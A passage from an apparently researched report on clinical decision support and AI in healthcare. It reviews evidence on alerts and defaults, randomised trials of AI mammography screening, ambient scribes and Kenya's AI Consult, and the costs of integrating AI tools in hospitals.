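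Kawamoto and colleagues concluded that a system must minimise the effort of receiving and acting on its advice. But they also found that systems that asked clinicians to record a reason for rejecting the advice had a success rate 41 percentage points higher than systems that didn't. This requirement adds work only for clinicians who reject the advice. Designers can therefore make advice more attractive by making it easier to follow or harder to reject.

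The review compared different trials, so the systems with automatic advice may have had other advantages, such as better funding. It also counted successes without measuring their size, and in a large trial even a tiny improvement can be statistically significant.

### Why the average gain is small

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients and found that decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the typical comparison group, 39% of patients received that care, so the typical tool would raise the figure to about 45%. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median gain was only 0.3 points.

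These results don't contradict the 2005 review, because Kwan and colleagues included only trials of tools built into software that clinicians already used routinely. Their average therefore shows how much integrated tools achieve, but not how much worse a separate program would have done. They also compared trials of tools with and without particular features.

| Feature of the tool | Extra gain (percentage points) | 95% interval |
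|---|---|---|
| Clinicians must acknowledge the advice and give a reason for not following it | 4.8 | 0.1 to 9.6 |
| Clinicians can carry out the action inside the tool | 4.4 | 0.9 to 7.9 |
| The tool interrupts other work | 3.2 | −0.4 to 6.7 |
| The advice appears without a click | 2.4 | −3.5 to 8.2 |
| Designers specifically considered workflow | 1.2 | −2.7 to 5.2 |
| Designers consulted users | 0.1 | −7.3 to 7.5 |

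The second row is the best support for the friction view, since a reminder with an order button saves the clinician from finding the order screen. But the reviewers tested 18 such features, and about one would look significant by chance. The result about giving reasons is less likely to be due to chance, because a 2005 review also found it, as did a review of 162 trials described in *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*. The three reviews probably share some trials, though. The intervals in the last three rows are too wide to show whether those features help.

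Clinicians often don't use a tool even when it is part of the health record. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* that clinicians used decision support 34.2% of the time, according to Healthcare Economist. Only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies reported how often the tools were used. If clinicians used the tools in Kwan's review as rarely, an overall gain of 5.8 points would mean a gain of about 17 points when they did use them.

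Hospitals also install tools that don't address the reason for the problem. Kwan and colleagues describe a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a broad-spectrum antibiotic. The doctor who sees it worries that a very sick patient will get worse, and a reminder about the public health harms of antibiotics doesn't address that worry. Kwan and colleagues suspect that hospitals often choose decision support because it is easy to deploy. If so, low effort for the hospital leads it to adopt tools that are convenient but don't address the problem.

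SPS's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* summarises an editorial that blames the difficulty of building good tools inside commercial EHRs. The trials give this explanation little support. Those that used Epic, a commercial EHR, had gains 3.8 points larger than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. A quarter of all the trials had gains of 10 points or more, and one reached 62, but the reviewers couldn't work out what most of the successful ones had in common.

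### How a default works

Every order screen in an EHR opens with defaults, such as a dose, a quantity or a checkbox setting, that take effect unless the clinician changes them. The clinician keeps the same choices, but the default requires no action. In terms of the switching condition, making the new option the default moves the friction from that option to the old one.

The University of Pennsylvania's health system tried two defaults to get doctors to prescribe generic drugs, the cheaper equivalents of brand-name ones. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) describes both. In the first, a doctor who searched for a brand-name drug saw only generic versions and had to click on another tab to see the brands. Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points. In the second, the prescription was for the generic unless the doctor ticked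 a new checkbox labelled "dispense as written".

After the second change, generic prescribing rose from 75% to more than 98%, according to Penn Medicine. The share of brand-name prescriptions therefore fell more than tenfold, from 25% to under 2%, although the drugs were no better than before. The study, led by Mitesh Patel, compared prescriptions before and after the change and wasn't randomised, but generic prescribing rose immediately, so a gradual trend can't easily explain the increase.

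The checkbox probably worked better than the list because it required no change of habit. A doctor who had always ordered a drug by its brand name could keep doing so, and the patient would still get the generic. The result shows how often doctors leave a setting alone rather than how many came to prefer generics.

*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a default for a more demanding kind of care. The trial covered older patients with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure at 11 American hospitals. Palliative care relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness. At first, doctors had to order a consultation with a palliative care specialist themselves. The hospitals then switched, on randomly chosen dates, to an automatic order that doctors could cancel.

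The default raised the share of patients who had a consultation from 16.6% to 43.9%, and consultations happened about a day sooner. More patients went on to hospice care. The default didn't shorten hospital stays, which was the trial's main aim.

### One prediction, shown two ways

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists five ways a hospital can deliver a prediction: a pop-up that clinicians must acknowledge, a score they can look at when they want, a list of high-risk patients, a link to a set of suggested orders, and a message to a particular team.

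Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared the first two in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University's neurology clinics. When a patient checked in, a statistical model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the EHR randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up with an icon or the icon alone. Hovering over the icon opened the same pop-up, so both groups had access to the same advice and the same ways to respond.

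Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up and in 4% of the 307 visits with only an icon. The same model produced the warnings in both cases, and the main difference was how easy they were to miss.

The difference in actual care was smaller. Clinicians documented an assessment in 22% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of visits with an icon, compared with 8% of similar visits a year earlier. About half of those who responded to the pop-up by choosing to assess the patient recorded no assessment, and some may have clicked only to close it. The same clinicians saw both versions, so they may have learned to wait for the pop-up and ignore the icon. The researchers recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group in the following month, so the trial can't show whether the extra assessments prevented any.

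The pop-up took more effort to ignore than the icon, and clinicians acted on it far more often. Unobtrusive tools take no effort to ignore, a weakness that the friction view tends to leave out.

*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicted whether a kidney transplant would fail within a year. The model had an AUC of 0.92, and doctors at the Charité hospital in Berlin could see its estimate in the EHR with one click and no loading time. The researchers hoped it would prompt doctors to talk with patients about what to do if the transplant failed. Over a year, 39% of patients whose doctors had the model recalled such a conversation, compared with 40% of the others.

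One doctor reported using the model at every visit, and the rest at 30% of visits or fewer. The doctors blamed lack of time, the separate tab and the absence of alerts, but also said that the estimate had no immediate consequence for treatment. Several had called it irrelevant to their daily work during the tool's design, so the researchers left out alerts. With only 76 patients, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. All the patients already had poor kidney function, so the doctors may have known who needed the conversation. Alerts would have made the doctors look at the estimate without making it more useful.

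### When the alerts add up

If interruptions work, each team in a hospital has a reason to add its own. Clinicians who see too many alerts become less responsive to all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue, and may override them, or dismiss them without doing what they advise. Even in the Vanderbilt trial, where neurologists helped with the design and only 8% of visits qualified for a warning, clinicians chose not to assess the patient after 58% of the pop-ups.

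Suppose a doctor sees 10 important alerts a day and acts on half of them. The hospital adds 20 less important ones, and the doctor now acts on only 30% of each kind. That means the doctor acts on 9 alerts a day instead of 5, but only 3 of them are important. Researchers testing the new alerts would count six extra actions and call the trial a success, unless they also measured how often the doctor acted on the old ones.

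A prompt that makes one task easier can also make the doctor's day longer. If each alert takes 8 seconds to read and dismiss, the 14 new ones that the doctor ignores waste almost two minutes a day. The six the doctor acts on would each have to save about 19 seconds to make up for it.

Researchers seldom measure this total load. Only 19 of the 129 trials in Kwan's review mentioned alert fatigue when describing the tool's design. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found measures of workflow or process in just 13 of 275 publications about medical AI. The direct evidence for fatigue in the trials is also weak. The 14 trials in Kwan's review that ran alongside other decision support showed gains no smaller than the rest, but this comparison is rough and doesn't measure how many alerts each clinician saw.

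Hospitals could interrupt clinicians only for urgent problems and show everything else without interrupting them. Only three trials in Kwan's review tested tools whose appearance depended on urgency, which is far too few to tell whether this helps, though the idea seems sensible. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* recommends matching the interruption to the seriousness of the problem. It also suggests why weak alerts accumulate. Administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety incident, whereas clinicians wanted it to change care.

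Clinicians are right to dismiss an alert that fires for the wrong patient, so a high override rate isn't always a sign of fatigue. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues therefore set out to find and repair faulty alerts while keeping those that improved care (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025).

### Moving the work to someone else

In Courtright's trial, doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the automatic orders, yet fewer than half of the patients saw a palliative care specialist. In *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*, Raeke (2024) suggests that the hospitals may have had too few staff. The trial neither required nor prevented hiring. Doctors could now order a consultation without effort, but a specialist still had to see the patient. The trial's researchers estimated that consultations shortened the median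 stay by 9.6% for patients who had one only because of the automatic order, so a staff shortage may have hidden a benefit.

A cancer trial in Tennessee dealt with this by giving the extra work to a particular person. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) randomised 15 clinics. Each week an algorithm used a simple points score, not machine learning, to find patients who might need palliative care, and a researcher checked their charts for mistakes. At seven clinics, the oncologist received a message that the patient would be referred unless the oncologist objected and gave a reason. If the oncologist did not object within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient, explained palliative care and offered an appointment.

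In those clinics, 43.9% of patients had a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% in the others. Oncologists objected for about one patient in ten. Among the patients who died, 6.5% had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the other clinics. Quality of life didn't measurably improve among the patients who answered the surveys. The algorithm also picked out patients at the other clinics, but their oncologists got no message and no nurse phoned, so the trial can't separate the effect of the default from that of the nurse.

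Reminding a doctor to do the work seems to achieve less than arranging for someone else to do it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Manz and colleagues in which machine learning triggered nudges reminding doctors to talk with seriously ill patients about their wishes. Documented conversations rose fourfold, from 3.4% to 13.5%, but most patients still had none, perhaps because the nudge reminded doctors to have the conversation but didn't shorten it. The two trials measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

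A tool's business case can leave out the work it creates for colleagues. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a cost study of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, assumed that staff would reassess patients after false alarms but assigned no separate cost to that work. The sepsis model in the earlier example raised 95 false alarms per 1,000 patients. If a nurse spent three minutes on each, checking all 95 would take nearly five hours.

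### Defaults for contested decisions

These studies show that effort has a large effect on what clinicians do, but mostly for decisions where the better choice was already clear. Three quarters of the Pennsylvania prescriptions were generic before the checkbox appeared, and guidelines recommended palliative care for many patients who weren't getting it. The choices were also easy to undo. A doctor can change a prescription, and a patient can refuse a consultation. More than a third of the patients the Tennessee nurse was due to phone refused one.

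The Pennsylvania study included one drug that doctors disagreed about. Synthroid, a brand-name thyroid hormone, can supply different hormone levels from its generic version. Doctors insisted on the brand in 22% of Synthroid prescriptions, compared with about 2% overall. So they overrode the default more often when they saw a medical reason to. The study doesn't show whether their objections were correct.

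A diagnosis is usually harder to judge than a generic drug. Suppose clinicians notice and correct a quarter of all wrong defaults. If the default is right for 98 patients in 100, between one and two get the wrong care. If the default is an AI diagnosis that is right for 85 in 100, about 11 get the wrong care. That could still be an improvement if clinicians working alone would have misdiagnosed 20. But wrong suggestions misled most of the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, and a default would make a wrong suggestion easier to accept.

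Clinicians seem to want more control when the stakes are higher. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. About 75% would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, and 44% would for critically ill ones. The researchers also showed 11 clinicians mock alerts about which fluid to give patients with infections, and 10 preferred a version that let them opt in to the change over one that made them opt out. The two versions also differed in wording, and nobody was treating a real patient, so this is weak evidence of what clinicians would do at work.

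A hospital could choose a middle option between a default diagnosis and no default. When an AI flags a possible serious condition, the EHR could automatically order a blood test or a second opinion, which does little harm if the AI is wrong, and leave the doctor to order any treatment. That would make the AI's suggestion easier to check without making it easier to act on a mistake. The hospital would also need staff to handle the extra tests or second opinions.

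## Randomised trials of AI in patient care

The trials of alerts and defaults mostly tested simple rules, so they don't show how much AI improves care. The best evidence on that comes from trials in ordinary practice that randomly assign patients or clinicians to have an AI tool or not.

### Mammography in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led from Lund University randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard method or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

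*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI, 12% fewer than the 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard.

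The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the fall in interval cancers, partly because sensitivity is calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which fits the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers would have appeared at a later screening, and finding them early may help, but some might never have caused harm. The trial can't yet show how many were of each kind, although the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, which are more dangerous.

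### Why a screening service would want it

An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. A service that screens 100,000 women a year with two readers needs 200,000 readings, so it would need about 88,000 fewer with AI. If the fall in interval cancers is real, it would also have 21 fewer of those. The drop in readings would be obvious in the first year's staffing plan. Counting the interval cancers would take two years, and their total would vary by a dozen or so from year to year by chance.

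Reducing workload is therefore probably the stronger reason to adopt the software, while the accuracy results reassure a service that it can safely drop a reader. The researchers link the case for adoption to staff shortages, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. A public programme also employs the radiologists and keeps any savings on staffing. American clinics normally use one reader, so they have no second reading to drop.

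Some services adopted AI before the final results. The Capital Region of Denmark began giving low-risk mammograms to a single reader in 2021, and Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023. In Germany, 12 screening sites let radiologists choose whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares about 261,000 women whose radiologists used it with about 202,000 whose radiologists didn't. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled no more women for further tests. The study wasn't randomised. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, so the sites gained accuracy but missed most of the possible saving in labour. German programmes are short of radiologists too, and expect more work as guidelines extend screening to younger and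 older women.

England has started its own trial with nearly 700,000 women. Replacing a human reader with AI could create some new work. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation on past mammograms from five screening services, AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.5. But the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with the reader's 5.5%, and someone would have to settle disagreements between the AI and human readers.

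### Ambient scribes

Two American trials published in 2025 randomly assigned clinicians to use ambient scribes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) gives the full results of the UCLA trial, which tested Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot with 238 doctors in 14 specialties over two months. Compared with doctors who had no scribe, those with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX cut it by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

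Doctors in the trial used DAX in only about 34% of visits and Nabla in 30%, and the results average over all visits. If Nabla made no difference in the visits where doctors didn't use it, it must have saved roughly 30% of the writing time in the visits where they did. Using it in every visit would probably save a smaller share, because doctors presumably turned the scribe on when they expected it to help.

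Both scribes seemed to make work more bearable. Scores on a 40-point scale of burnout and working conditions improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla. DAX saved almost no time, so doctors using it must have felt better for some other reason, such as not having to type while a patient talks. Doctors knew which group they were in, and disappointment among some of those without a scribe may have exaggerated the difference. Doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes. According to UCLA Health, these were mostly omissions and wrong pronouns.

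The University of Wisconsin's trial gave Abridge's scribe to 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in three waves of 22, six weeks apart. This let the researchers compare each person with colleagues still waiting and with their own earlier weeks. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.62. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, too little for the researchers to consider meaningful.

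Clinicians also spent 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, a saving that hardly changed when outliers were removed. They seemed to save 30 minutes of work outside working hours, but that result depended on a few extreme days. When Afshar and Baumann (2026) left out the top 3% of observations in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, it shrank to 11 minutes and could have been chance. UW Health nonetheless announced in *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* that the scribe had reduced documentation time by 30 minutes a day. This seems to be the less reliable figure for work outside working hours, reported as documentation time.

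The Wisconsin clinicians typically used the scribe for 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA. To join, they had to be willing to use it, complete the training and own an Apple device, so the trial measured the scribe's effects only among clinicians who wanted one.

No randomised scribe trial of similar size seems to have appeared in 2026, but a comparison of 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who didn't supports the same conclusion. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation in an eight-hour day. Over five such days, that saves 80 minutes, enough for four 20-minute appointments. But adopters saw only half a patient more per week, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Their clinics mostly hadn't used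 the saved time for more appointments, and many doctors would probably prefer that they didn't.

Scribes do much better in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut primary care clinicians' documentation time by 69% in mock consultations, a threefold improvement and the largest time saving in any of these studies. In practice, patients interrupt, bring up several problems at once and have long records, and doctors leave the scribe off for much of the day.

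### Redesigning AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a language model built into the health record. They could click a button to ask it for feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

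*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda rebuilt the tool to run without a click. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up appears only for serious problems, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

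Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In one early version, closing a red alert triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda also found that a quick answer mattered more than the extra ability of slower "reasoning" models. When the system slowed under heavy use, engineers rewrote it to respond in under three seconds on average.

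In January 2025 Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The software ran invisibly for the other half, so Penda could count the alerts they would have received. Its main measure of use was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this share was nearly the same in both groups, at 35% to 40%. The clinicians who could see the warnings mostly weren't acting on them, even though they had received training and the tool took no effort to open.

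Penda then started coaching. An experienced user at each clinic helped colleagues, managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and clinicians saw how their own rate compared with everyone else's. Some clinicians had been writing up visits after the patient had left to collect medicines, and had to learn to do it during the visit. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The least responsive clinicians improved for a while and then slipped back.

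To measure quality, 108 physicians rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. After coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (interval 7% to 18%). In the month before, the reduction in treatment errors was 4%, which could have been chance. Coaching may explain the improvement, but Penda also fixed the slow responses and adjusted the alerts during that first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of those changes.

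The paper's figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Patients in both groups reported similar results when Penda phoned them eight days later. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group weren't feeling better. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

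### The follow-up trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether AI Consult helped patients. Outside researchers led the team, but it included three Penda staff who had also worked on the first study. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

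It failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. These raw figures are misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 585 patients to the comparison group and 90 to the AI group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate that this means between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. AI may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

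The evidence that the notes improved was clearer than the evidence that patients' health did. Experts rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record higher in the AI group. These ratings don't show that care improved and the trial was too small to detect the effect on health, because software that checks the record will tend to produce better records even if care stays the same. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes reflected better care at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinic who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

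The Kenyan result also has more favourable explanations. Many patients in primary care have minor illnesses that clear up by themselves, as one of the researchers points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Measuring an effect on deaths or hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients. Fourteen days is also too short for some real benefits to show. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If she had missed it, the child might well have seemed no worse two weeks later.

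Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. Unlike the earlier coaching campaign, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, because the researchers wanted to see what happened in routine care. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so AI Consult was almost effortless to use, but clinicians still didn't fully follow most of its serious warnings.

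### Heart tracings and the clinicians who act on them

The EAGLE trial, which Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues published in 2021, tested AI that checks electrocardiograms, routine recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a weak heart pump. Doctors can't reliably see these signs on the tracing, but an ultrasound of the heart can then confirm the problem. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams in the American Midwest, with 22,641 adult patients, either to receive the AI's results or not.

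Within 90 days, clinicians diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it. The odds of a diagnosis were 32% higher with the AI (confidence interval 1% to 61%). The AI flagged about 6% of patients. About half of the flagged patients had an ultrasound when their clinicians saw the result, compared with 38% when they didn't, so the alert led to an extra ultrasound for roughly one flagged patient in nine. The trial didn't test whether earlier diagnosis led to longer or healthier lives.

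Results varied widely between clinicians around this average. A later analysis by David Rushlow and colleagues (2022) compared the 41 clinicians who most often ordered an ultrasound in response to the alerts with the other 124 who received them. The 41 diagnosed a weak heart in 34% of their flagged patients, compared with 17% for the rest. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a clinician who doesn't order the test can't make the diagnosis. The frequent users were more often nurse practitioners and physician assistants than doctors. They may have welcomed the help more, or doctors may have had better reasons to think a particular patient didn't need the test. All the clinicians received alerts from the same software, so its accuracy and design can't explain the difference.

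### How close is any of this to tenfold?

The table expresses each result as a ratio. A tool that halves the number of errors, for example, is a twofold improvement.

| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Improvement | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish mammography | Readings per 100 women | 200 | 112 | 1.8 times | No |
| Wisconsin scribe | Clinicians with high work exhaustion | 56% | 35% | 1.6 times | Unlikely |
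| Swedish mammography | Cancers missed at screening | 26.2% | 19.5% | 1.3 times | Unlikely |
| EAGLE | Patients diagnosed with a weak heart | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.3 times | Unlikely |
| Kenyan follow-up trial | Treatment failures | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.3 times after adjustment | Yes |
| Penda's first study | Visits with a treatment error | 57% | 50% | 1.1 times | Unlikely |
| Swedish mammography | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.1 times | Yes |
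| UCLA scribe (Nabla) | Time per note, relative to no scribe | 100% | 90.5% | 1.1 times | Unlikely |

The Wisconsin row compares the same clinicians before and after they got the scribe, so it is less reliable than the others. However, the trial's randomised comparison also found less burnout.

None of these improvements reaches twofold. The two largest are in the work and wellbeing of staff, and the effects on patients' health are smaller or uncertain. To miss a tenth as many cancers, a screening service would have to find more than 97% of them. Yet hospitals have bought many AI scribes, and UW Health went from 66 users in the trial to about 800. So tools with gains of this size can spread, at least when they reduce their users' work.

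A tenfold gain is most plausible in cost. The language model in the Kenyan trial cost 4 cents per patient, and no doctor could review a record for ten times that. But Penda wasn't paying doctors to review every visit, so AI Consult added a service rather than replacing an expensive one. Patients in the AI group also received antibiotics worth 15 cents less on average. That saving would more than cover the cost of the model, but not the cost of building and supporting the software.

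In some clinics, AI scribes replace expensive human ones. According to Afshar and Baumann, the number of UW Health clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of these scribes fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. If that is an annual figure, an AI scribe at $2,000 a year would cost a tenth as much. MGRI Blog's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026) reports a comparison of 198,000 emergency department visits in which human scribes saved doctors 3.3 minutes per note and AI scribes saved 1.6. The visits weren't randomised, but the result suggests that the advantage of AI scribes over human ones is their price, not their performance. Most doctors in the comparison had no scribe of either kind, so their alternative to AI was typing the notes themselves.

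### Would newer models or redesigned work do better?

A defender of the tenfold rule could reply that these trials underestimate AI because they test old models and add them to old ways of working. The models were clearly old. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in 2021. GPT-4o was already behind the best models when the Kenyan trial started, and further behind when the results came out a year later. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability."

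In Kenya, experts approved 92% of the red alerts they reviewed, but clinicians fully followed 20%, so a model that gave perfect advice would have fixed the smaller problem. A newer model might also notice problems that GPT-4o missed or word its advice more convincingly, but the trial does not show how much that would help. Penda designed AI Consult to switch models easily, so a trial could compare two models in the same clinics with the same alerts.

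The second half of the reply is stronger. The Swedish trial did reorganise the work by removing a reader, and this produced the largest gain in the table. But a radiologist still read every mammogram at least once, so readings could fall by at most half, however good the software was. They fell by 44%. If AI alone cleared the 90% of mammograms with the lowest risk and two radiologists read the rest, readings would fall tenfold, from 200 per 100 women to 20.

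None of these trials tested that arrangement, which would leave some women with no human reader and require a service to decide who is responsible when the software misses a cancer. Even if it proved safe, the tenfold rule would not explain why hospitals adopt AI. A service gets the tenfold saving only after it has bought the software, learned to trust it and reorganised its staff, so it needs some smaller reason to begin.

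## What happens when AI is installed in hospitals

After buying an AI tool, a hospital still has to connect it to other software, test it, approve it, train people to use it and check that it keeps working. The integration cost is what the hospital spends on this work, excluding the price of the tool. Few hospitals publish figures, and those that do are mostly large academic centres with specialists on staff.

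### From purchase to first use

A hospital has to connect an AI tool to its data before using it. A model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, for example, needs their vital signs and laboratory results as they arrive, and hospitals label and store these differently. Duke University's health system spent nearly $220,000 on validating and connecting a single kidney disease model, according to Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017) in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*. If every hospital has to repeat that work, spreading a model is expensive even though copying it costs nothing.

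The hospital then has to check whether the model works on its own patients, which is called local validation. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu et al., 2022) describes doing this for two models at Stanford. The audits took 115 person-hours, about three weeks' work for one person, but the team needed eight to ten months to finish them, so the amount of labour explains little of the delay.

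Pennic (2026) reports in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* that 93% of health systems deploy AI, but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. These figures are rough because the survey covered just over two dozen leaders, according to UPMC (2026), whose Center for Connected Medicine helped produce it.

Security staff check where patients' data will go and who could read it. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio delayed connecting its files to the chatbots Copilot and ChatGPT until it had secured its shared folders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. Lawyers negotiate who is liable for mistakes and what the vendor may do with the data. Hospitals also have to find the money. Jain and colleagues put American spending on health IT at about $46 billion a year, but hardware, cybersecurity and salaries leave little of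 that for new AI tools.

Someone then decides where the tool's output will appear and who will see it. A tool that does its narrow task well can still be of little use if it doesn't fit the way people work. In *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025) studied a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario where ten occupational therapists tried two language models for three weeks each. The models turned the therapists' jottings into formal visit notes. They fit the work poorly because the therapists all took notes differently, some worked in schools and others at the centre, and visit notes were only one of several kinds of document that took up their time. The evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show how much time the models saved or added.

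Training follows, and the hospital has to keep monitoring the tool for as long as it uses it, because a model can get worse without anyone changing it. Parikh and colleagues studied the algorithm that prompted cancer doctors to talk with seriously ill patients about their wishes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of patients at high risk of death that it correctly identified fell by about 7 percentage points. Google Cloud, which sells AI services to hospitals, also warns that unpredictable costs and technical complexity threaten to keep projects from growing beyond pilots (Hughes, 2026, *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*).

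### England's chest-imaging programme

The best account of these steps at scale is *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the NHS in England. In 2023 the NHS gave 66 of its 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, £21 million to install AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans, or about £318,000 per trust. The trusts belonged to 12 regional networks, and each network chose one tool for all its members. The researchers followed ten of the networks, three of them closely.

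| | Contracts signed | Tool in use on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
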